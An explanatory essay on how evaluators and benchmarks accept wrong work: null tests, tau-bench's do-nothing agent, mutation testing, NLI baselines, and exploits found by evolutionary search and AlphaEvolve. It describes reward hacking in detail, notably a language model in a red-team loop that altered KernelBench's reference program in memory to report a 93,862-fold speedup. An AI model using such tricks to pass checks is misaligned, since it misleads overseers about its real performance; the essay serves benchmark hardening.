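# Exploits that null tests of an evaluator miss and strong optimizers find

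## Evaluators, trivial candidates and the null test

An evaluator turns a piece of work into a score. It may be a suite of tests that a program has to pass, a simulator that measures how far a virtual robot walks, or a language model that grades answers. It may also be a reward function, the formula that assigns points during reinforcement learning (a training method in which a system comes to repeat whatever earned it more points). Engineers build evaluators because nobody has time to inspect ten thousand programs or conversations by hand. The work being scored is called the candidate. It can be an answer, a program, a design, or everything an agent did during a task. An agent here is a program, now usually built around a language model, that acts by calling tools such as a search function or a booking system.

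An evaluator only approximates the intended task, which is what its builder wants done. A false positive is a candidate that the evaluator accepts although it does not do the intended task, and a false negative is one that does the task but is rejected. A false positive is also called an exploit, a term that emphasizes that a person or process can use it repeatedly but does not imply bad intent. That process is often an optimizer, meaning any process that uses the score to choose candidates. Examples include evolutionary search, which breeds new designs from the best of the last batch, reinforcement learning, and a script that draws a thousand answers from a model and keeps the one with the top score.

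Suppose a hotel's head housekeeper wants clean rooms (the intended task) but has only ten minutes to check a whole floor, so she works from a short list: bed made, bin empty, towels folded. The list is the evaluator, and each room as the cleaner leaves it is a candidate. A room with dust swept under the bed passes, which is a false positive. A spotless room with its towels hanging on the rail fails, which is a false negative. If the cleaners hear every evening which rooms passed and adjust their work, they are the optimizer, and over some weeks they will put more of their effort into beds, bins and towels, even if nobody means to cheat. Before she trusts the list, the housekeeper could run a null test by trying it on a room that nobody has touched since the guest left.

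### The usual trivial candidates

The null test works the same way in computing. The builder gives the evaluator candidates too trivial to have done the task and checks that they receive no credit. Five kinds of trivial candidate are common, and they catch different faults. Some of the examples below come from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which audited ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents.

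- Empty output is a blank answer or an empty file. It exposes an evaluator that takes missing evidence for success, such as a script that searches the answer for errors, finds no answer, and therefore finds no errors. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, had a fault of this kind: where the right answer was "N/A", the language model that served as judge accepted an empty reply.
- Constant output is the same answer to every question. It exposes an answer key that leans one way, or test inputs on which the right answer hardly moves. KernelBench asks for fast code for graphics processors and checks it on random numbers, but some of its functions barely respond to those numbers. One of them takes the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to one, so the mean is identical for every input of a given size. A program that returned that single number and computed nothing would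 match it. (Constant answers that somebody has tuned to beat a language-model judge are no longer trivial, since the tuning is itself a search.)
- Random output shows how far guessing gets. On questions with four options it gets a quarter of them right, so here the builder has to compare the score with chance and not with zero. A random candidate that beats chance points to answers that are too short or too few.
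- Unchanged input is the broken program handed back as it came, or a text offered as its own translation. It exposes tests that never touch the fault they are supposed to check, and similarity scores that reward copying.
- The do-nothing agent starts the task and stops. It exposes tasks whose goal already holds at the outset, and tasks in which the right outcome is that nothing changes.

### The reference solution

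An evaluator that rejects everything passes the null test, so the builder also runs a reference-solution check, submitting a solution known to be right and confirming that it receives full credit. This check is not sufficient alone either, because an evaluator that accepts everything passes it. Passing both shows only that the evaluator correctly judges at least one right candidate and a few wrong ones.

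OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, would have benefited from the second check. Its graders look for particular elements on live web pages. After the benchmark's release, changes to those pages broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, so an agent could do a task correctly and still fail. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. OSWorld had no automatic solver that could replay a right answer for every task. Running one monthly would have revealed the broken tasks. A null test would have missed them, because the trivial candidate scores zero whether or not a task is broken.

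The check also needs a correct reference solution, which can't be taken for granted. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests customer-service agents on emotional customers. It replays a reference trajectory for each task, which is the full sequence of actions that should solve it, and adds a manual review of all 580 tasks. Of these, 101 had to be corrected. For some tasks that every model failed on every trial, a human operated the tools and succeeded, which is good evidence that those tasks are hard and not broken.

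### A do-nothing agent on τ-bench

τ-bench (tau-bench) had reference solutions and no reported null test. The company Sierra released it in June 2024 to test customer-service agents. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools, talks to a customer whom a second language model plays, and has to do what the customer asks so far as the policy allows. There are 50 tasks set in an airline and 115 in a shop. Its makers reported no result for any trivial agent, and they had company: of the other nine benchmarks in the audit, eight lacked one too.

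Zhu and colleagues ran the missing null test in July 2025. An agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the Airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the Retail tasks (about 7 of 115). An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had scored 35% on Airline.

An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks because of how the evaluator scores them. At the end of a conversation, the evaluator compares the database with the state it should be in and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for a required piece of text. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the booking, see that the fare does not allow a refund, and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never looks up the booking and takes no other action. If the task requires no text, both pass.

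Tasks in which the agent should leave the database alone belong in the benchmark. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard of agent results, DeepSeek R1 scores 10%, or five of 50 tasks, and GPT-4.1 scores 16%. If the leaderboard applied the same rule, R1 failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, most likely by changing things it should have left alone. These tasks therefore measure restraint, which many agents lacked, but they cannot measure whether an agent that held back had a reason to. For this reason, the 38% that Zhu and colleagues give as the overestimate of performance is exact only for the do-nothing agent. For a competent agent, it is an upper limit on the credit that came from this fault, since that agent may have checked the fare and refused for a valid reason.

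τ-bench also has a stricter measure, pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, a wiki article, defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of k independent trials of a task. The measure is there to penalise agents that succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Against the do-nothing agent it backfires. An agent that does nothing does it the same way every time, so it keeps its 38% at every k, while an agent whose behaviour varies can only lose ground as k grows.

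Zhu and colleagues also tested a slightly less trivial candidate, a "spamming" agent that prints the entire database into the conversation. It passed 40% of the Airline tasks and 9.6% of the Retail tasks. Reading a database does not alter it, so this agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. It also passes tasks where the required text is a fragment such as "4" or a phrase copied word for word from a record, because the printed database is bound to contain that text. This adds only one task in Airline and about four in Retail, but the do-nothing agent fails all of them. A builder who ran only the do-nothing agent and repaired every task it passed would have left these tasks unrepaired.

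### What became of the benchmark

Sierra released two successors, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. The maintainers keep the original repository as a historical release and mark it as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru. Meanwhile, several groups checked the answer key and found that it also had faults.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, prints two of the wrong reference solutions. In a shop task, the agent exchanges an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the agent sends a $150 certificate over a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the passenger wants neither. Replaying the reference solution cannot reveal such a mistake, because the answer key is drawn from that same solution; somebody has to check the solution against the policy. In the corrected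 airline task, the agent should look up the customer and write nothing to the database, so an agent that does nothing also passes unless the grader checks something besides the database.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in grading or specification, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Of the 13 agents in the table for the full set, four score below the 38% achieved by the agent that returned immediately. τ³-bench corrects wrong expected actions, clarifies ambiguous tasks and tightens evaluation criteria, changes that Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* credits to Amazon's audit and to contributions from Anthropic and others. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, counts more than 75 such fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Sierra reports that frontier models now routinely pass 80% of tasks in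 the older domains.

In *J-tau* (October 2026), Yano, Hirako and colleagues translated the benchmark into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. They also found that empty responses could still inflate a model's average score. The framework treated an empty response as an infrastructure fault, retried up to three times, and then left the trial out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline trials with an empty response and scored 93.3, the highest airline score among the eleven models compared and well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3. When empty and malformed responses were counted as failures, it scored 28.7.

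This fault differs from the 2025 one, in which an agent that gave no answer passed. Here, the evaluator left unanswered items out of the denominator. An agent that never answered would presumably have had no average to report, and a builder who expects a null test to return either zero or an embarrassingly high score might mistake a blank for a crash and move on.

Counting empty replies as failures catches an agent that says nothing, but not one that replies to every request by declining it, which also leaves the database unchanged. For its experiments on the retail part of τ²-bench, *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each of 96 blocked tasks with a feasible twin. It records how often an agent abstains from a task it could have done, so an agent that always declines gets every twin wrong.

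### A score of zero

The do-nothing run on τ-bench shows the null test at its best. It required no knowledge of airlines, and one non-zero score was enough to prove a fault in a benchmark that Anthropic had cited when announcing a model. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because wrong candidates that nobody tried might still pass. Zhu and colleagues wrote a sample report to show other builders good practice, and in it a trivial agent scores 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". But on about five τ-bench tasks, the do-nothing agent also scored zero, while an agent that dumped the database passed.

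## Why rejecting trivial candidates does not imply rejecting all wrong ones

A row of zeros on the null test shows that a few bad answers failed. The builder usually also wants to conclude that any answer that scores well from now on will have done the task. That conclusion needs an extra premise, which is easier to see with some notation.

Let A(x) mean that the evaluator accepts candidate x, and let T(x) mean that x does the intended task. The exploit region is the set of all candidates for which A(x) is true and T(x) is false. The argument then has three steps:

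1. None of the trivial candidates does the task, and the evaluator rejects all of them.
2. An evaluator that rejects simple wrong candidates also rejects complex ones.
3. Therefore the exploit region is empty, or at least small.

Step 1 is a repeatable observation that a handful of points lie outside the exploit region. The reference-solution check adds one more, since a correct candidate lies outside the region by definition. Step 2 generalizes from those points to all the others, and the conclusion does not follow without it. For example, an evaluator could reject five specific trivial candidates and accept everything else. It would pass the null test and accept the reference solution, but its exploit region would contain every wrong candidate except those five.

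The best reason to believe step 2 is that nobody would build that evaluator. People write evaluators with the task in mind. If one of them rejects an empty answer, it probably does so because it checks for something the task requires, and the same check should stop many other wrong answers. Step 2 is therefore a generalisation that may hold for most evaluators people write, but it can fail for one that somebody wrote in good faith and tested sensibly.

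The word "small" in step 3 can also mislead, because an exploit region can be a tiny share of all possible candidates and still contain the ones that a search reaches. How much search that takes is a separate question.

### A grader for sorted lists

Suppose the task is to sort five whole numbers between 0 and 99. The grader's builder does not want to write a second sorting program, so the grader checks only three properties of the output. The output must contain five numbers, each number must be at least as large as the one before it, and the numbers must have the same sum as the input. Every correct answer has all three properties.

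Take the input 42, 7, 93, 15, 60, which adds up to 217.

| Candidate | Output | Length | Order | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty output | (nothing) | fails | passes | fails | rejected |
| All zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | passes | passes | fails | rejected |
| Unchanged input | 42, 7, 93, 15, 60 | passes | fails | passes | rejected |
| Right answer | 7, 15, 42, 60, 93 | passes | passes | passes | accepted |
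| Four zeros, then the sum | 0, 0, 0, 0, 217 | passes | passes | passes | accepted |

The empty output also fails on every other input. All zeros pass only if the input is five zeros, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening if the builder draws the numbers uniformly at random. The unchanged input passes if the numbers are already in order, about 0.92% of the time. In both cases the output is correct, so a builder who sees the unchanged input pass three of three hundred tests has not found a fault.

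An output of four zeros followed by the sum passes on all ten billion inputs, but it is correct for only the 496 inputs where at least four of the five numbers are zero.

Each of the builder's three checks rejects at least one of the trivial candidates, so the null test confirms that all three checks work. But the grader lacks a fourth check, that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The trivial candidates do not reveal this gap because those that change the numbers also change the total, so the sum check rejects them. For the input in the table, the grader accepts more than 800,000 different lists of non-negative whole numbers, only one of which is correct.

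### The coupling effect

Software testers have relied on something like step 2 for almost fifty years. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the program's tests to see whether any fail. If many of these altered programs, called mutants, pass every test, the tests need strengthening. The test suite is an evaluator and each mutant is a wrong candidate (apart from the occasional one whose change doesn't affect the program's behavior), so mutation testing works like a null test with thousands of candidates instead of five.

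Real faults are often more complicated than a mutant's single altered symbol. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed that tests that uncover simple errors also, in many cases, uncover much more complex ones, and they called this the coupling effect. Without it, there would be little point in catching mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) treats mutants as worth catching only if they are coupled to real faults.

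The evidence for the effect is good. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, recall early experiments in which tests that caught all the single mutants of a program also caught up to 99% of a sample of double mutants and 99% of a sample of triple ones. To study faults from real code, they undid past changes to 25 open-source Java projects, one at a time, and kept the reversals that made a test fail. They then combined these faults at random into 1,126 pairs. Of the tests that caught the faults separately, about 99.9% still failed when both were present. When they combined up to 64 faults in one large mathematics library, the figure was still 99.0%.

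*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined whether 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs were coupled to any of 230,000 mutants. The researchers found coupling for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed a new or stronger kind of mutation. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all, which the researchers regard as an inherent limit of the method. Tests that catch every mutant therefore still leave a sizeable minority of ordinary programming mistakes uncovered.

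Gopinath and his co-authors also explain why one fault so rarely hides another. In a program with two stages and a fault in each, the first fault causes a wrong value to reach the second stage. The first fault stays hidden only if the faulty second stage turns that wrong value into the correct program's output. If the second stage has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, n^m functions could replace it, and n^(m−1) of them give the required output for that one input. If every faulty version is equally likely, the chance that the first fault stays hidden on a given test is therefore n^(m−1)/n^m, or 1/n, which is tiny for any program with a wide range of outputs.

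### Wrong candidates picked because they pass

The problem with step 2 is its assumption of "equally likely". Programmers do not choose their mistakes to pass the tests, and Gopinath et al. paired faults at random. An optimizer, however, keeps candidates because of their score, so it favors wrong candidates that the evaluator scores highly.

The sorting grader can reject two faults separately but accept them together. Suppose the right answer is 7, 15, 42, 60, 93. Setting the first four numbers to zero lowers the total by 124, so the grader rejects the list. Adding 124 to the last number of the right answer makes the total too high, so the grader rejects that list too. With both faults present, the errors cancel and the grader accepts 0, 0, 0, 0, 217. A random change to the last number would almost never produce 217, as the formula predicts, but a candidate chosen for its score has 217 there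 because that number makes the list pass.

This grader would even do well in a small mutation test. Changing any single number in the right answer changes the total, and swapping two unequal numbers breaks the order, so the grader rejects both kinds of simple fault, but it still accepts the complex one.

If an evaluator rejects 99% of the wrong candidates a process produces, it accepts 100 out of every 10,000. An optimizer drops the other 9,900 and continues from those 100, so the 99% figure describes only the candidates the optimizer discarded.

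The inventors of mutation testing allowed for this exception from the start. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states that a program that passes a suitable set of tests is either correct or "pathological". It assumes that a competent programmer who understood the task would not write a pathological program, because such a programmer's mistakes leave the program close to a correct one. Testers call this the competent programmer hypothesis. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) accepts that several rigorous studies have established the coupling effect, but finds the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis inconclusive, even for human programmers. Nothing keeps an optimizer guided only by the score close to a correct program. The program that returns four zeros and the sum, for example, does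 no sorting, and no small correction would make it sort.

Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for some very restricted kinds of program, including decision tables, which are lists of rules that match yes-or-no conditions to actions. If every rule in a table has its own distinct set of actions, tests that catch all the table's simple mutants are guaranteed to catch every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. Without that restriction the guarantee doesn't hold, which they show with two tables of four conditions each. The first table acts if conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer, and the second acts if conditions 2 and 4 do. Their eight test inputs, out of sixteen possible, catch every mutant of the first table. All eight contain an even number of yeses, and the two tables do the same thing whenever that number is even. The second table therefore passes all eight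 tests but is wrong on the other eight inputs.

The same report describes an early "beat the system" experiment, which measured how mutation testing performs when someone tries to get a fault past it. A highly skilled person received programs with known errors and looked for test data on which the wrong program gave right answers while all its mutants failed, so that the program would have passed mutation testing. He got five of the 25 errors, spread over 11 programs, past the system. One of the programs was FIND, an algorithm by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, with a subtle bug planted in it. Mutation testing could not guarantee the discovery of that bug in this worst-case experiment, yet people using the method for ordinary debugging had found it easily in earlier work. This person chose the tests and left the wrong program alone, whereas an optimizer faces fixed tests and changes the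 program. Still, the experiment is the nearest thing in this literature to a direct comparison between ordinary use and deliberate attack, and the method was weaker against someone trying to beat it.

In *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020) later searched for combinations of program faults that are harder to detect than the individual faults, because such combinations challenge debugging tools more. In their small example with three tests, one fault sends the program down the wrong branch and another inverts the values it returns. Two tests catch each fault on its own, but only one catches the combination.

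Such combinations are rare among randomly chosen faults. In the Java study, two of the 1,126 random pairs met the technical definition, which requires that any test able to catch the combination also catch each of its faults separately. Wong and colleagues therefore searched small and medium-sized programs exhaustively to learn what the combinations look like. Most involved fewer than four faults, usually in the same method or class. A search that tried combinations with these traits first then found large numbers in bigger programs, where earlier search methods had found hardly any. These combinations are not exploits, because the definition requires at least one test to catch them. Still, they show that a targeted search can find many combinations even when only about two in a thousand random pairs qualify.

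Passing a null test is even weaker evidence that an evaluator rejects wrong candidates than passing a full round of mutation testing. The coupling effect applies to tests that catch all or nearly all simple faults, and rejecting five trivial candidates falls far short of that. Most of these candidates are also far from any correct answer, so an evaluator can reject them with a rough check and still accept a slightly damaged version of the correct solution.

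### Partial-input baselines

Researchers who build language datasets have argued over the same inference. Their main example is SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each a premise followed by a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For example, the dataset counts "Animals are outdoors" as entailed by a premise that animals are running, although running animals are not necessarily outdoors.

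To check such a dataset, researchers train a model that sees only the hypothesis, called a partial-input baseline. This model cannot judge how the two sentences are related, so if it does much better than chance, the dataset must contain some unintended clue. For example, crowdworkers tend to use certain words when asked to write a contradiction. Here the dataset is the evaluator, and the baseline is a candidate that should fail. The baseline is much more capable than an empty answer because it has learned from hundreds of thousands of examples to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

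Researchers also called the examples that the baseline got wrong "hard", and they took a low score as evidence that a whole dataset was difficult. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) set out to show that neither conclusion follows. They began by constructing two datasets that any full-input model could cheat on.

In the first, they copied every hypothesis three times, once with each label, and replaced each premise with the name of the correct label. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because the same sentence appears with all three labels. But a model that sees the whole input can copy the label from the premise and score 100% without comparing any sentences.

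A careful builder would catch this trick by also training a model on the premise alone. The second dataset defeats that check too. Feng and colleagues put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
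| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it. In the most extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. Both baselines then score at chance, while a model that has memorised the nine entries is always right.

It might seem that only a saboteur would produce such a dataset, so the third experiment used SNLI as it stands. A classifier based on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, got 88.28% of the examples right when it saw both sentences and 70.10% when it saw only the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues then gave the hypothesis-only version one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 percentage points is 15% of the 29.9 points that the hypothesis-only model had missed,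 and this is the sense in which the new model solved 15% of the "hard" examples. (The figure is a net one. If the extra word also spoiled some answers that had been right, the model solved more than 15%.)

In one of these examples, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly answered that the premise contradicts the hypothesis. It seems to have learned this from the most similar training examples, which also pair "camera" with a crying child and are labeled contradiction, since the people in the captions tend to smile at cameras. Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. A noun carries some information about a scene, and a person forced to guess might use it the same way. But no human reader would say that the word "camera" contradicts "The young boy is crying", and the model gets full marks for treating it as if it did. At the least,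 an example that a model can solve from the hypothesis and one noun is not hard in the sense that the label "hard" was meant to convey.

Adding more baselines helps only with the tricks that the builder has thought of. Feng and colleagues remark that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a rule-based system that solves the task. They also cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected the wrong answers to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which saw the full input, solved it easily. They suspect that SWAG was just difficult enough to fool the classifiers used to build it. That is plausible, but we can't tell from BERT's high score whether BERT used a flaw in the dataset or was better at the task.

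### When the baseline succeeds

The opposite mistake is to assume that once a weak candidate has exposed a flaw, stronger candidates must owe their scores to it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this assumption in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using models trained on SNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset. On the ordinary test examples, a model given only the hypothesis scored 70%, much like the one in the earlier study, and a model given both the premise and the hypothesis scored 91%. The first score proves that a model can classify many examples correctly without the premise, but it doesn't show whether the second model used the premise.

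To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that a simple model had answered correctly, mostly by relying on the suspect clues. They rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. In one hypothesis, a girl rides an ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, which made the hypothesis false. The new premise put her on the ox in the Sahara, which made it true. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would give the old answer and get the edited example wrong. They prepared 300 such examples from SNLI and 300 from a related dataset, in which a model judges whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

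The full-input models mostly changed their answers when they should have. In the related dataset, they got about 75% of the edited examples right, compared with 82% of the ordinary ones. The SNLI examples are divided into six groups of 50, one for each possible change from one label to another, and accuracy was between 76% and 90% in five of the groups. A simple model that uses words and short phrases got only 16% of the SNLI edits right, so the vocabulary of the edited sentences did not reveal the answers.

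The score was 42% on the sixth group, in which the answer changed from neutral to entailment, and averaged 73% over all six groups, compared with 91% on ordinary examples. Some of the drop may come from the edited sentences being unusual, but Srikanth and Rudinger attribute a cluster of confident mistakes in the related dataset to clues that overrode the context. The models had learned to use the premise but still relied on the clues in some cases.

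The same kind of edit would help show how much of GPT-4o's score on τ-bench came from the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Researchers could change those tasks so that doing nothing fails, then count how many GPT-4o still passes.

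## Narrow, compositional and adversarial exploits

Some exploits that optimizers find are so simple that a null test, such as scoring an empty output, would have caught them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from people who run evolutionary searches. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions of them. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program returned an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no items out of order.

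The exploits that a null test misses tend to have at least one of three properties:

- A narrow exploit works only in a small part of the candidate space. Five trivial candidates, or even a few thousand random ones, will probably all land outside it.
- A compositional exploit needs several parts that earn nothing alone. If a and b are two changes to a failing candidate, the evaluator rejects the candidate with only a or only b, but accepts it with both. Trivial candidates are usually too simple to contain both parts. (The four zeros and the sum that fooled the toy sorting grader are an example.)
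- An adversarial exploit is shaped to the particular evaluator. Builders try the same blank answers and idle agents on every evaluator, so these candidates are not aimed at the weak points of any of them.

Every exploit depends on some fault in the evaluator, so "adversarial" needs a stricter test. An adversarial exploit depends on how one team built its evaluator, and would probably fail if a second team wrote its own from the same description of what to measure. The empty list would probably pass both evaluators, because the fault is in the description, which asks only for output in order. Neither "adversarial" nor "exploit" implies intent, and evolutionary search produced several of the clearest cases.

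### Narrow exploits

Karl Sims, whose virtual creatures became famous in 1994, bred bodies made of connected blocks to swim in simulated water. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors grow when something changes quickly. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + θ², where θ is how far the bounce advances through its cycle during the step, in radians. If θ is 0.01 (about 630 steps per bounce), the weight gains 1% in energy over 100 steps. If θ is 0.5 (about 13 steps per bounce), its energy grows roughly five billion times over 100 steps.

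Sims's creatures exploited the same kind of error. Some twitched small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator would have left a motionless creature in place and moved an ordinary swimmer at about the right speed, so it would have passed both the null test and the reference-solution check.

A narrow exploit can be easy to find. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop a plane landing on an aircraft carrier, with a score that rewarded low stress on the plane and its pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed: it exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no force and gave a perfect score to a landing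 that would have wrecked the plane. A null test that left the brakes off would have missed the overflow. Applying full pressure throughout might have revealed it, but a builder who expects that to fail has little reason to try it.

Mathematicians have met the same problem with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs and an evaluator scores what they produce. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon". Their first problem was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals, which earlier work had proved cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, and it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. A computer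 usually estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the function behaves unusually at those points. A constant or smooth function would not expose this flaw. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a restriction that worked on similar problems.

Another of the 67 problems asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Tao (2025), in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, explains that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that the differences between distances fell within the tolerance. If the tolerance were one billionth of the width of a unit square, a corner placed at random in the square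 would land that close to a given corner about three times in a billion billion. A null test is therefore unlikely to find an exploit this narrow, though a trivial candidate may still happen to trigger it. Here, a constant candidate, with every corner on the same spot, has all its distances equal to zero and might have exposed the fault at once, unless the evaluator already rejected polygons with no area.

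The published scoring rule divides the error by the square of the shortest side, which penalizes placing corners close together. With that rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three other corners at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four.

An exploit's share of the search space also depends on how one draws candidates. Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved player, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Nearly every square on an infinite board is far away, so in principle the exploit region is enormous. But a builder who tested the tournament with a random player would most likely have it pick squares near the middle,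 and would never have seen a crash.

### Compositional exploits

Peter Krcah, who continued Sims's work on a different simulator, bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then switched to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower scores nothing on that measure, so the new evaluator would have passed a null test that the old one failed.

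The next creatures scored almost ten times as high as before, still without jumping. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot, which had been the lowest block, swung high into the air. A high score requires both the length and the kick, because a long pole that stands still scores zero and a short creature that topples the same way lifts its foot only slightly. This exploit is not adversarial, because any simulator that used Krcah's second measure would give it a high score.

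An exploit can also be narrow, compositional and adversarial at once. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots shrank to a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The exploit is narrow because it works only for very small bodies. It is compositional because a small robot that lies still goes nowhere, and with a larger one the simulator uses shorter steps and detects the collision in time. It is adversarial because a simulator with a different time-step rule would not push the robot along.

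The clearest compositional case in the AlphaEvolve experiments concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. The task is to find the smallest share of triangles that a large graph must contain for each possible share of edges. Each graph AlphaEvolve submitted was plotted as a dot, with its share of edges on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. The evaluator joined neighboring dots with straight lines and measured the area below them, with a smaller area being better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under the true curve, which Alexander Razborov had already proved to be the minimum.

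Two graphs are enough to reproduce the fault. The first has its points split into two equal groups, with every pair of points in different groups joined. It has half of all possible edges and no triangles. The second is built the same way with three equal groups, and has two thirds of the possible edges and two ninths (22.2%) of the possible triangles. No graph with either of those edge shares can have fewer triangles. Halfway between them, at seven twelfths of the edges, the straight line joining the two results is at 11.1% triangles, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 11.9%. Scoring by the line therefore gives credit for graphs that cannot exist.

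Both graphs are correct answers, and an inspector who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong. The search gets undeserved credit by choosing dots so that the straight lines between them cut below the curve. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a proven limit on how fast the share of triangles can rise, and the search then converged to the right answer.

### KernelBench task 046

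KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, scores a correct program by its speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's. An honest candidate can raise this ratio only by running faster. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that raised it by increasing the reference program's running time instead.

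The model was looking for exploits in task 046, which asks for a fast way to average blocks of numbers in a three-dimensional grid. Its program found the reference in the computer's memory and changed it to do a lot of pointless arithmetic before each timed run. The evaluator reported a 93,862-fold speedup. If the candidate took a tenth of a millisecond, the reference must have taken more than nine seconds.

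The exploit has several parts, and none of them earns undeserved credit alone. A correct program of ordinary speed gets its deserved score of about 1. Finding the reference in memory changes nothing by itself. Slowing the reference does not help a candidate whose answers are wrong, because the evaluator also compares outputs. The slowed reference must still give the right answers, or a correct candidate will fail the comparison. The exploit is also adversarial. It would not work against an evaluator that used the same ratio but ran the reference in a separate process, which the candidate could not reach. The repaired evaluator later included this change.

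The usual trivial candidates don't expose these exploits. A program that returns nothing fails the comparison, and the reference program submitted as a candidate scores about 1, as it should.

Zhong and colleagues used two kinds of attacker. A blind attacker sees the task but not the evaluator's code, while a source-aware attacker may read the code as well. None of 49 blind attempts on task 046 found the idea of slowing the reference, and source-aware attackers used it successfully twice. It is tempting to conclude that access to the code made the difference, and it probably helped, since the code shows that the score is a ratio and how the evaluator computes it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks:

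- Forty-nine failures do not rule out a modest success rate. If each blind attempt had a 6% chance of finding the idea, all 49 would still miss it about one time in twenty.
- The paper does not give the number of source-aware attempts behind the two successes, so there is no second rate to compare with the first.
- The source-aware attackers worked in a loop in which another model patched each exploit before the next attack. They may have turned to the reference because easier exploits no longer worked, whereas a blind attacker that finds an easier exploit has no reason to look further.

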